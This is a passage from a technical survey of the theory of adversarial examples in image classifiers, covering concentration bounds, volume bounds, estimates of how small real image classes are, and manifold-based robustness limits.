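So at least half of all images lie within about 1.16√n flips of an error, wherever the errors are. That works out to 33 of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, and 261 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The paper rounds the constant up to 1.17. The calculation uses the normal approximation, which is exact only in the limit of large n. For a guarantee at every n, the paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the constant to 1.52.

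### Other concentrated distributions

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replaced the isoperimetric inequality with the concentration function α(ε) from the continuous bounds, so the argument doesn't require knowing which set grows least. If the error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of the inputs lie within b₁ of an error. At most a fraction α(b₂) of inputs then lie farther than b₁ + b₂ from an error. The proof uses the same argument by contradiction as the continuous bounds, but applies it to the error region instead of a target label's region.

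If the error rate is 1% on uniformly random images in the unit cube, the earlier bound on α(ε) implies that at least half of these images are within an L2 distance of 0.93 of an error. Spread evenly over all pixel values, this distance works out to 8.5 grey levels per value in a 28 by 28 grey image and 0.61 in a 224 by 224 colour image.

The general theorem also covers inputs whose n values are independent but follow different distributions, such as images in which some pixels are nearly always black and others are evenly spread. At an error rate of 1%, at least half of such inputs lie within 2.30√n changed values of an error (arithmetic). This is about twice the number for random bits, because the proof covers every choice of distributions. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for these inputs, an attacker can find the nearby errors in time that grows only as a power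 of n, if the error rate isn't negligible.

Natural images don't meet the condition, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The 2018 paper leaves open whether the distribution of images is concentrated in some other way.

### Perfect classifiers and very rare errors

None of these results apply to a perfect classifier, because it has no error region to expand. The two spheres have such a classifier, which only needs to measure a point's distance from the origin. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for them without measuring that distance. In many dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each sphere about 1.64 (the last two figures are calculated from the radii). Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore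 connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated, which separates the two classes.

The calculated limits in the next table show that, as an imperfect classifier's errors become rarer, the upper limit on the typical distance to an error increases only slowly. The middle columns show the number of pixel flips within which at least half of all black-and-white images have an error. The last column shows the largest possible average L2 distance to an error on a unit sphere in 500 dimensions.

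| Error rate | Flips, 28 by 28 | Flips, 224 by 224 | L2 distance on the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 144 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 33 | 261 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 52 | 417 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 73 | 582 | 0.23 |
| 1 in a trillion | 98 | 788 | 0.31 |

Doubling the limit from its value at a 1% error rate requires cutting the error rate to about 1.6 in a million. Testing on random inputs can't establish that a classifier is exempt from the theorem. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10 million inner points, its error rate could still plausibly be 3 in 10 million, and the limit at that rate works out to 0.22. The two-layer network's measured distance of 0.18 is below that limit.

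Mahloujifar and colleagues show that unless the error rate falls exponentially as n grows, the distance to an error becomes negligible relative to the size of the space. With an exponential decline, the distance can remain a fixed share of the image. For example, suppose a classifier is wrong only on black-and-white images in which at most a quarter of the pixels are white. A typical image is then n/4 flips from an error. In the 28 by 28 format, that is 196 flips, and the error rate is about 1 in 10^46 (arithmetic).

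### Random noise and directed changes

The two-layer network passed 20 million random tests with errors close to most inputs, because random changes rarely point towards an error. We can see why by considering an input at L2 distance d from a flat boundary. The shortest change that crosses it has length d and points straight at it. A random change of length L has only a small component in that direction, with a typical size of L/√n, because its squared length is shared among n perpendicular directions. The random change typically has to be about √n times as long to cover the distance d. More exactly, it crosses the boundary with probability

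1 − Φ(d√n/L),

which is 16% when L = d√n and never reaches one half, since half of all directions lead away from the boundary. The factor √n is 28 for a 28 by 28 grey image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, cite earlier work that found the same growth with √n for linear and quadratic classifiers.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared directed and random changes to the inputs of trained networks. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) into two-class problems and trained a network for each. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks. For each image on which a directed attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random changes with L2 size up to a fixed multiple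 of the attack's, and recorded whether any caused a mistake. The table gives their results on test images. The last column is the calculated share for a flat boundary at ten times the attack's size.

| Dataset | Images fooled by a directed attack | Of these, fooled by random changes, 2 times the size | 5 times | 10 times | Flat boundary, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
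| GTSRB | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% | 0% |

Random changes twice as long as the directed one almost never fooled a network, even with 2,000 attempts per image. At ten times the length, however, assuming a flat boundary overestimates the networks' sensitivity on Fashion-MNIST and greatly underestimates it on the other datasets. The attacks may not have found the shortest change. If the true distance on CIFAR-10 were half the attack's length, the flat-boundary estimate would rise from 0.003% to more than 99% (arithmetic). Real boundaries may also curve, which matters more for longer changes.

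Sutton and colleagues conclude that adding random noise is an inefficient way to find or remove adversarial examples. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images didn't significantly reduce the success of directed attacks, and it greatly reduced accuracy. They make an exception for cases where the distance from typical inputs to the boundary approaches zero as n grows, because random changes then keep a fixed chance of crossing it.

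Rare errors under random noise imply that many noisy images are close to an error. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value in one photograph produces copies that follow a concentrated distribution, whether or not photographs in general do. If a classifier mislabels 1% of these copies, at least half of them lie within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error. The noise itself has a length of about 39 in a 224 by 224 colour image (arithmetic). Clipping the copies to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't weaken the bound, because clipping never moves two images farther apart. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that mistakes on visibly noisy images and adversarial examples may be related in image models too.

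### Measuring concentration in image datasets

Whether concentration explains the weakness of real classifiers depends on the distribution of real images, which we can only sample. Gilmer and colleagues made a first attempt to test this with MNIST. They cut the image space with a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. The average L2 distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to the network's errors was only 1.3. The digits are less concentrated than points on a sphere because they vary mostly in a few directions, and an error region at the end of one of these can be far from most digits.

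In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method that searches for a region containing at least a given share of the images but gaining as few as possible when expanded. A search over all possible regions would fail because it could pick out individual training images and reveal nothing about new ones, so they allowed only simple shapes. For L-infinity changes, they grouped the densest training images into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For L2 changes, they used a union of balls. They then measured the share of test images in the region and in its expansion. They proved that the estimate converges to the true concentration if the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates and the search finds the best region each time, which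 their practical search doesn't guarantee.

The table compares their regions with robustly trained networks from papers published in 2018 and 2019. An input is "vulnerable" if a perturbation of the stated size can cause an error. For the networks, the "vulnerable" figure is the success rate of published attacks.

| Dataset and perturbation | Network: error rate | Network: vulnerable | Region found: error rate | Region found: vulnerable |
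|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

In the first row, the network is close to the estimated limit. In the other two, concentration accounts for only part of the network's vulnerability, even though the region found contains slightly more errors than the network makes. For smaller error rates on CIFAR-10, the method found regions that grew from 5.9% to 18.1% of the test images under L-infinity changes of 8/255, and from 5.14% to 5.83% under L2 changes of 0.49.

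Apart from sampling error, these figures can only overstate how concentrated the images are, because a better search might find a region that grows less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found such regions with a single flat cut instead of many boxes. For Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, they proved that the best cut against L-infinity changes depends on only one value, like the one-pixel classifier in the cube. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best cut against L2 changes is across the direction of greatest variation. The distance from any image to a flat cut also has a simple formula, and flat cuts need about a tenth as many samples as boxes, or fewer, for a stable estimate.

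On CIFAR-10, this method lowered the estimate of unavoidable vulnerability to L-infinity changes of 8/255 from about 18% to less than 7%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't the main cause of adversarial examples on the datasets they tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, restates the sphere bound and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

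The estimates show that a robust error region exists, but they do not show that any training method can produce a classifier with those errors. The estimation method also does not use the images' labels, so the region it finds may consist of images that any reasonable classifier would get right.

### Errors on ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with two classes that form Gaussian clouds on either side of a boundary. The region of a given small size that grows least lies at the end of one cloud farthest from the boundary. A classifier with this error region would mislabel the clearest examples of a class and correctly label all the borderline ones, whereas trained classifiers tend to make errors near the boundary.

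They therefore measure how ambiguous each image is, using CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 70% of people call an image labelled "cat" a cat and 25% call it a dog, the image's uncertainty is 0.55. A value of 0 means everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 means another label is equally popular, and 2 means everyone chose the same alternative label. The images that leading classifiers mislabelled had much higher uncertainty than randomly chosen images.

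Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for regions that grow slowly, but accepted only regions whose average uncertainty was about as high as that of the classifiers' errors. The estimated limits on robustness were much lower than with unrestricted flat cuts, both for L-infinity changes of 8/255 and for L2 changes of 0.5. This suggests that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability than concentration alone. But the minimum uncertainty comes from the mistakes of existing classifiers, so these limits apply only to classifiers that make similar mistakes. A classifier that handled ambiguous images better could exceed them. So could one that answered "don't know" for such images, which Zhang and Evans propose as a way to improve robustness.

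## Why real image classes can escape the volume bounds

The volume bound of Shafahi and colleagues applies to a class of images only if the class is not too concentrated in any part of the cube. Real image classes are far too concentrated to meet this condition, so the bound does not determine whether a classifier could be robust on them.

### How small a class can be before the bound fails

In a decision region that fills at most half of the cube, the images safe from perturbations of L2 size ε occupy a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If a class occupies less volume than that, all of its images could be safe. The bound accounts for this by multiplying the safe volume by U, the highest density of the class.

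Suppose that a class fills a share exp(−kn) of the cube, which is the volume of a smaller cube with sides of length exp(−k). Its density must reach at least exp(kn) somewhere, so the guaranteed share of vulnerable or misclassified images is at most

1 − exp(kn − πε²)/(2πε).

Since ε² is n times the mean squared error, the bound is above zero only if the mean squared error exceeds about k/π. A class is localised if k stays above some positive number as n grows. The table shows this threshold for different values of k (all figures are calculated).

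| k | Side of a cube with the same volume | Change per value at which the bound starts, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.0031 | 0.997 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 0.79 | 0.46 | 127.5 |
| 3.14 | 0.043 | 255 |

The bound covers changes of 8 grey levels per value only if the class is nearly as large as the whole cube. At k = 0.79, the bound applies only to changes large enough to turn any image into uniform mid-grey, which already lets an attacker change the label of any image outside the grey image's class. Above k = 3.14, the bound guarantees nothing for changes of any size, because no mean squared error can exceed 1.

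The counting bound for the pixel grid has the same weakness. By Dai and Gifford's theorem, images that resist changes to about c√n values make up a fraction of the grid smaller than exp(−2c²). The theorem can rule out that a whole class resists such changes only if c is at least √(kn/2), which means changing a share √(k/2) of all the values. This share works out to 63% at k = 0.8 and 100% at k = 2.

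### Counting natural images

Dube gives a simple reason to expect natural images to be extremely rare. Doubling the sides of an 8-bit grey image with n pixels turns each pixel into a block of four. Each block has three new values, which can take 256³ (about 16.8 million) combinations. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar, so a smaller number t of these combinations give an image of the same class. Doubling the sides therefore multiplies the number of possible images by (256³)^n but the number of images in the class by only t^n.

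If each new value could take 16 of its 256 levels, t would be 16³ = 4,096. Doubling the sides of a 28 by 28 image would then divide the class's share of the grid by about 10^2,832. After many doublings, k would approach ln 16, or about 2.8 (arithmetic).

Dube doesn't measure t but expects it to fall as resolution rises, because finer detail has less power in natural images. The argument requires only that t stays below 256³. If the class excluded just one of the 16.8 million combinations, its share would still go to zero, but k would be about 0.00000002 and the volume bound would hold almost unchanged at any resolution in use today. Whether real classes escape the bound therefore depends on the size of k.

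### The volume of real classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated k for the classes of VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB, the three collections they also used for targeted attacks. For each class, they found the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They computed the smallest box with sides along these directions that contained all the class's images. The volume of the box is the product of its n side lengths, and k is minus the logarithm of the volume, divided by n.

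A box drawn around fewer than n images is flat in some direction, so it has no volume. VegSeed has 300 images per class and Food-30 has 500, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. For the same reason, they used images no larger than 96 by 96 pixels, where n is 27,648. They also estimated the volume of each whole dataset by averaging over 10 random samples of 35,000 images.

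| Estimated k | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

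At k = 0.80 and n = 3,072, the bound starts only at an L2 size of about 28, half the diagonal of the cube. Two images of random static are typically only about 22.6 apart. At k = 2.91, the bound starts at 96% of the diagonal. The average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels fills about 10^−1,067 of the cube, while the theorem allows the safe images at ε = 10 to fill up to 10^−138. Dividing these volumes shows that a safe part that large would have room for about 10^929 classes of that size.

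The researchers' attacks typically succeeded with mean squared errors from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 or less. Even an error of 0.0001 would require k below 0.0003. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore call the bound's prediction for these classes meaningless.

Most of the localisation is common to the whole dataset. At 32 by 32 pixels, k is only 0.11 higher for an average ResynthDB class than for the whole dataset, presumably because all ten generators make images with smooth surfaces and sharp outlines. The difference grows with resolution in every dataset, reaching between 0.24 and 0.60 at 96 by 96 pixels.

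### How reliable are the estimates?

A class can fill much less of the cube than its box does. A box around a thin ring, for example, includes the empty middle. Using the box therefore makes the estimates of k too low. The shortage of original images biases them upward, especially at high resolution.

When n is close to the number of images, a sample always has some directions in which its own images happen to vary little, although new images would vary more. These directions make the box too thin. For N independent images from a normal distribution, a standard formula for the determinant of a sample covariance matrix implies that k is too high by about

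½ [1 + ((1 − r)/r) ln(1 − r)], where r = n/N.

With 30,000 images, this is 0.03 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96 by 96. This increase would explain about a sixth of VegSeed's rise from 0.80 to 2.91 (arithmetic).

However, the augmented images aren't independent. For VegSeed, each original supplied 100 of them, so the box may be missing directions in which one seed differs from another. Rotating and filtering also blur fine detail, which reduces the variation further. The true inflation could be much larger than the formula gives. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the augmentation as a numerical device, not as an attempt to sample the class faithfully. A direct test would build the box from some of the originals and check whether the others fall inside it.

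Part of the rise should be real, for the reason Dube gives. The estimates give the range available to each new pixel value when the sides double. For VegSeed, that range is about 29 grey levels going from 32 to 64 pixels, and only 8 going from 48 to 96. On the 8-bit grid, the rise must stop eventually, because even a class with a single image has a k of ln 256, or 5.5 (arithmetic).

Even allowing for these doubts, the bound does not cover changes of 8 grey levels per value. For it to do so, the lowest average in the table would have to be too high by a factor of about 260.

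### A check from image compression

Statistical models of images give an estimate of U without boxes or augmented copies. Such a model assigns a probability P(x) to every possible digital image. In principle, one can store image x losslessly in about −log₂ P(x) bits, so a good model gives short codes. Researchers report the average code length per pixel value, here called q. Storing 8-bit values directly gives q = 8 bits.

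1. No code can be shorter on average than the entropy of the true distribution, so the entropy is at most qn bits.
2. The entropy is the average of −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the true probability of image x. At least one image must therefore have a probability of 2^(−qn) or more.
3. Spread each digital image evenly over its own small box in the cube, as in Dai and Gifford's proof. Each box has volume 2^(−8n), so the density reaches at least 2^((8−q)n).
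4. Writing U as exp(kn) gives k ≥ (8 − q) ln 2.

The average must be taken over images that the model did not see in training. For CIFAR-10, *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports 2.43 bits per value, down from 2.51 for the model it builds on. It also reports 2.76 for a variant based on a different model. A simpler model in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (2026) needs 3.02 bits. The shortest of these codes implies that k is at least 3.9, and the longest implies that it is at least 3.5. Both exceed 3.14, so the volume bound guarantees nothing for CIFAR-10 as a whole at any perturbation size (arithmetic). Single classes are, on average, at least as concentrated, because knowing the label cannot lengthen the best code.

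The inequality works in only one direction, so we can't conclude anything about the images from a model that compresses them poorly. For example, one alternative in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* predicts the binary digits of each value separately and needs 8.02 bits per value on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 8 bits needed without compression.

One over-represented image could also make U large by itself. To exclude this, we can count images by code length. At most 2^(rn) images can have codes of r bits per value or less, and at most half of the probability can lie on images with codes longer than twice the average. Even with the longer code, which averages 3.02 bits per value, at least half of CIFAR-10's probability therefore lies on no more than 2^(6.04n) images. For that half, k works out to at least 1.36, which is higher than any class average measured with boxes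 at 32 by 32 pixels. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that the boxes are far larger than the classes inside them at this resolution. Testing how fast k rises with resolution would require codes for the same images at several sizes.

### Can U explain which images are vulnerable?

Shafahi and colleagues interpret U as a measure of simplicity, since a low U indicates a complex class whose images vary in many ways. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The input dimensions are almost equal, at 3,072 and 3,136, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10's lower U.

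Code lengths confirm the order. *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* reports 0.61 bits per value for MNIST at its original size, which implies a k of at least 5.1 for 8-bit values. But the bound is uninformative even at k = 3.14, so it predicts no vulnerability for either dataset and can't explain the difference between them. Complexity may still make images harder to classify robustly, for reasons outside the bound.

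The enlarged digits also show why input dimension alone doesn't determine robustness. Enlarging a digit replaces each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. Any perturbation of the small image has an enlarged version with b times its L2 size. Conversely, a classifier can average each block, which shrinks the L2 size of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, and then apply a robust classifier for small digits. The best achievable robustness therefore grows in proportion to b. U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of n, and the tolerable change per value stays the same at every resolution.

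Real classes might have no volume if their images lie on a surface with fewer than n dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening such a surface by adding a little random noise to every value, which makes U finite, though it may still be enormous. If the surface has few dimensions, noise of up to 8 grey levels in either direction gives a k of about 2.8, so the bound for the thickened class starts at changes of about 239 grey levels per value (arithmetic).

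### From small volume to robustness

An uninformative bound does not prove that robust classifiers exist, because two classes can both occupy the same tiny part of the cube. If a coin toss decides whether each photograph is labelled "heads" or "tails", both classes are as localised as photographs in general, but no classifier can be accurate, let alone robust.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, looked for conditions on the classes that determine whether adversarial examples can be avoided. Their word for localised is "concentrated". Their necessary condition concerns images in a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier is correct and resists all perturbations of L2 size ε on all but a share δ of the images. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its images in a set whose volume is at most exp(−εn) times that of the class's decision region.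 The proof shrinks the decision region by ε and applies the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, like the proof that most of a region lies close to its surface.

Pal and colleagues assume that no perturbation of size ε can take an image out of the ball. The images must therefore lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which fills at most exp(−εn) of the whole ball. This already gives much of the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem adds information only when the decision region is much smaller than the whole ball.

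Pal and colleagues' assumption is essential, because some classes in the cube are robust without being localised. In the earlier example, one class contains the images whose first value is below 0.45, and the other contains those whose first value is above 0.55. Each class fills 45% of the cube, and the one-pixel classifier labels both correctly under every perturbation smaller than 0.05. The assumption excludes these classes because they reach the walls of the cube.

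Real classes easily meet the necessary condition where a decision region is surrounded and does not touch the walls. Resisting every perturbation with the same L2 norm as a change of 8 grey levels in every value requires a k of at least 0.14 (arithmetic), and all the estimates above are much higher.

The sufficient condition in the same paper requires the classes to be mostly separated. If each class has a set that contains all but a share a of its images, and at most a share b of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier is correct and robust to perturbations of size ε on at least 1 − a − b of the images. This classifier assigns a class's label to every point that is within ε of that class's set and no other. It is robust for the same reason as the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues.

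The classifier is robust because the sets are separated. The proof never uses their volume, but small volume makes separation possible where the volume bounds would otherwise rule it out.

One of the paper's examples, converted to pixel values from 0 to 1, illustrates this. Class A consists of images whose first value lies between 0.495 and 0.505, and class B of images whose second value lies in that range. All other values are uniformly random. Each class fills 1% of the cube at every resolution, and the two overlap slightly. An image of class A is within 2ε of class B if its second value is within 0.005 + 2ε of 0.5, which has probability 0.01 + 4ε. At ε = 0.02, or about 5 grey levels in a single value, some classifier is therefore robust on at least 91% of the images. This is consistent with the volume bound, which for U = 100 applies only from ε of about 0.95 (arithmetic).

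In another example, on a sphere, U is infinite. The images of one class lie within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point, and their distances from the point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. In many dimensions, almost all of the area within 0.1 of the point is near the edge of that region, so an even spread of distances requires an extreme density near the point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can push only the closest 10% of the first class across it (arithmetic). Almost all of the second class is much farther from the cut.

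Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for images that lie near a union of flat, low-dimensional subspaces, one for each class. It reconstructs an image from a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. They can prove that its answer stays the same within a polyhedron around the image, which may extend far in some directions. On MNIST, they compared it with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. For images scaled to length 1, attacks confined to the polyhedra pushed the smoothed network's accuracy below 10% at an L2 size of about 0.4, but couldn't change the new classifier's answers. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets might not have this flat structure, and that their general theorem doesn't show how to build a robust classifier.

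### Are real classes separated?

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in four datasets, which bear directly on the sufficient condition. They treat the wide gaps in the test sets as a sign that closer pairs are rare, but in many dimensions a sample can have a wide gap between classes even if the classes touch. Suppose 50,000 colour images of random static, each 32 by 32 pixels, are labelled by whether their first value is below 1/2. The true gap between the classes is zero, and 6.3% of all possible images have an image of the other class within 8 grey levels. But the closest two images with different labels in the sample would typically differ by about 0.92 in the value where they differ most, more than four times the 0.212 measured in CIFAR-10 (arithmetic). A test set would look just as well separated, because random images are far from one another whatever their labels.

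Real photographs vary much less freely than static, so near neighbours should turn up in a smaller sample, but nobody knows how many photographs it would take. Yang and colleagues cite work that estimates the minimum error of any robust classifier by matching images of different classes. That work finds a minimum of zero at typical perturbation sizes, but its estimates also come from finite datasets, which may be too small to contain the near neighbours.

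Human vision is also evidence that image classes are separated. Pal and colleagues point out that people classify natural images well and keep their answers under small perturbations. If a change of 8 grey levels never turns a clear photograph of a cat into one of a dog, then clear photographs of cats and dogs are at least that far apart. The evidence is weaker for ambiguous images, which people disagree about even when they are unaltered.

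### Existing and being learned

A training method may fail to find a robust classifier even when the classes are perfectly separated. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of distributions in its "No Free Robustness" theorem. For every distribution in the family, a perfectly robust classifier exists and a learning algorithm finds a perfectly accurate one, but the training data don't contain enough information to learn robustness.

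A constructed dataset shows how this can happen. It contains a billion 32 by 32 colour images of random static, each labelled by a coin toss. The first value in each image is a fixed grey level for heads and two levels higher for tails. The images are at least about 20 apart in L2 distance, so a classifier that knows the whole list can find the nearest entry and resist perturbations of nearly half that size. A program trained on 50,000 of the images can learn to read the first value and will then label all the others correctly. But an attacker can set the first value to the level in between. The training data then give no information about the label of an unseen image, so any classifier learned from them is right about half the time at best.

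Real image classes are more regular than this list, so they needn't be as hard to learn. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness were much more robust on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. These findings are consistent with there being robust classifiers that current methods fail to learn, but they don't establish that any exist.

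### Answering "don't know"

Since real images fill so little of the cube, a classifier could assign labels only in a small neighbourhood of each class and answer "don't know" everywhere else. Shafahi and colleagues list this as one possible way to escape their bounds. Small changes could still move images out of a labelled region if the images in it were spread out, but most of those changes would produce "don't know" rather than a wrong label.

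The targeted version of the volume bound helps an attacker little in this case. For a target region with k = 0.80 at n = 3,072, the extra distance in that bound is 28, so the theorem again covers only perturbations about half as long as the cube's diagonal (arithmetic).

Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants to stop the program from working can still push images into the "don't know" region. How much this matters depends on the use. A program that sorts photographs can pass the doubtful ones to a person, but a car that can't read a stop sign needs some other safe response.

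Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested a related idea on MNIST. An ordinary classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so ruling out one digit raises the probability of the others. They trained a second network whose ten outputs could all be low at once. Under attack, this network was less confident in its answers, and its accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's for changes of up to about 0.1 per value. For larger changes, its accuracy fell further. The digit with the highest output still counted as the network's answer, so the experiment tested the effect of removing the constraint but not of allowing the network to abstain.

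A network must also learn where to abstain. Dube argues that no training set can contain enough examples of what lies outside the classes, because that space is so much larger than the classes themselves. Where examples are missing, the network may confidently label a meaningless image. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks do give confident labels to images that look like static, so low confidence alone is not a reliable signal for abstaining.

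## Image manifolds and perturbations that leave them

The volume bounds guarantee nothing for real image classes, because these classes fill almost none of the cube. Other researchers therefore assume that the images of a class lie on or near an image manifold, a surface with far fewer than n dimensions. For example, the photographs from a camera circling a cup form a closed curve in the space of all images. The curve has one dimension, however many pixels the camera has. Its codimension, the input dimension minus the dimension of the surface, is 150,527 for 224 by 224 colour images.

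A perturbation can move an image off the manifold or along it, to another image that the data might contain. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, give an example of each, in which a network labels a handwritten 5 as a 3. The perturbation along the manifold alters the digit in a way that people can see. The one that leaves the manifold makes minor changes to the background, and people still read a 5.

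Estimates of a real dataset's dimension depend on the method. Haldar and colleagues report values from 13 to 38 for MNIST and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, fitted flat subspaces and needed 86 directions to capture 90% of the variance in MNIST and 98 for CIFAR-10. Flat subspaces need more dimensions because a manifold can curve. Estimates based on the distances between neighbouring images can be too low, because the number of images needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. But even if the manifold had a few hundred dimensions, most directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space would point off it.

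### A bound for smooth generators

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, describe the manifold with a generator, a function g that turns a list of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. They assume that g is smooth, which in the simplest version means that two images are never more than L times as far apart as the lists that produce them, for some constant L. For any classifier, this limits the distance from a generated image to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently.

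The proof follows the one for the cube, with the generator in place of the map from Gaussian noise to pixel values. For label i, write the total probability of the lists whose images get any other label as Φ(aᵢ). Expanding that set by t raises its probability to at least Φ(aᵢ + t), so the lists that have label i and lie within t of it have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ). Their images lie within Lt of an image with another label. If we put t = η/L and add up the probabilities for all labels, we find that the share of generated images that can change label within a distance η is at least

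Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)].

If no label covers more than half of the images, this is at least 1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)), which is 83% at η = 2L. The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it also applies to perfect classifiers and to people. The upper limit on the average distance to another label falls slowly as the number of labels grows, from 0.80L for two equally common labels to 0.47L for ten and 0.28L for a thousand (arithmetic).

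This bound works where the volume bound fails because it measures a class by the probability of its lists rather than by its volume in the cube. A 100-dimensional surface in the cube has no volume, so the highest density of the class, U, is infinite, but the probabilities of the lists still add up to 1. The earlier bound for the cube is the special case where d = n and the generator applies Φ to each number, which gives L = 1/√(2π).

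The steepness L plays the role of U here. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length is about √d, the typical length of a list. If L is 1, a perturbation of size 2L is then 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. A steep generator makes the bound useless. In their example, the generator wraps a single normally distributed number around a circle of radius 1, with one full turn per unit. Then L is 2π and 2L is about 12.6, but no two points on the circle are more than 2 apart (arithmetic).

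When the generator stretches all distances by exactly L, a flat boundary between the lists of two labels attains the bound. Other boundaries can leave far more lists close to the other label. Fawzi and colleagues divide the space of lists into unit cubes with alternating labels, like a checkerboard. For d = 100, at least 99.4% of lists are then within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre (arithmetic).

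### The reported numbers

To test the bound, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100-dimensional inputs on SVHN and CIFAR-10, then attacked several classifiers on the generated images. The table gives the perturbation size large enough to change the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of an image.

| Dataset and classifier | Limit for any classifier | Measured along the manifold | Measured in any direction |
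|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For a uniform mid-grey image, 10% of the image vector's length corresponds to a change of about 13 grey levels per value. The limits are informative, unlike the volume bounds for these datasets, but they do not rule out classifiers at least ten times as robust as those tested, even against perturbations along the manifold.

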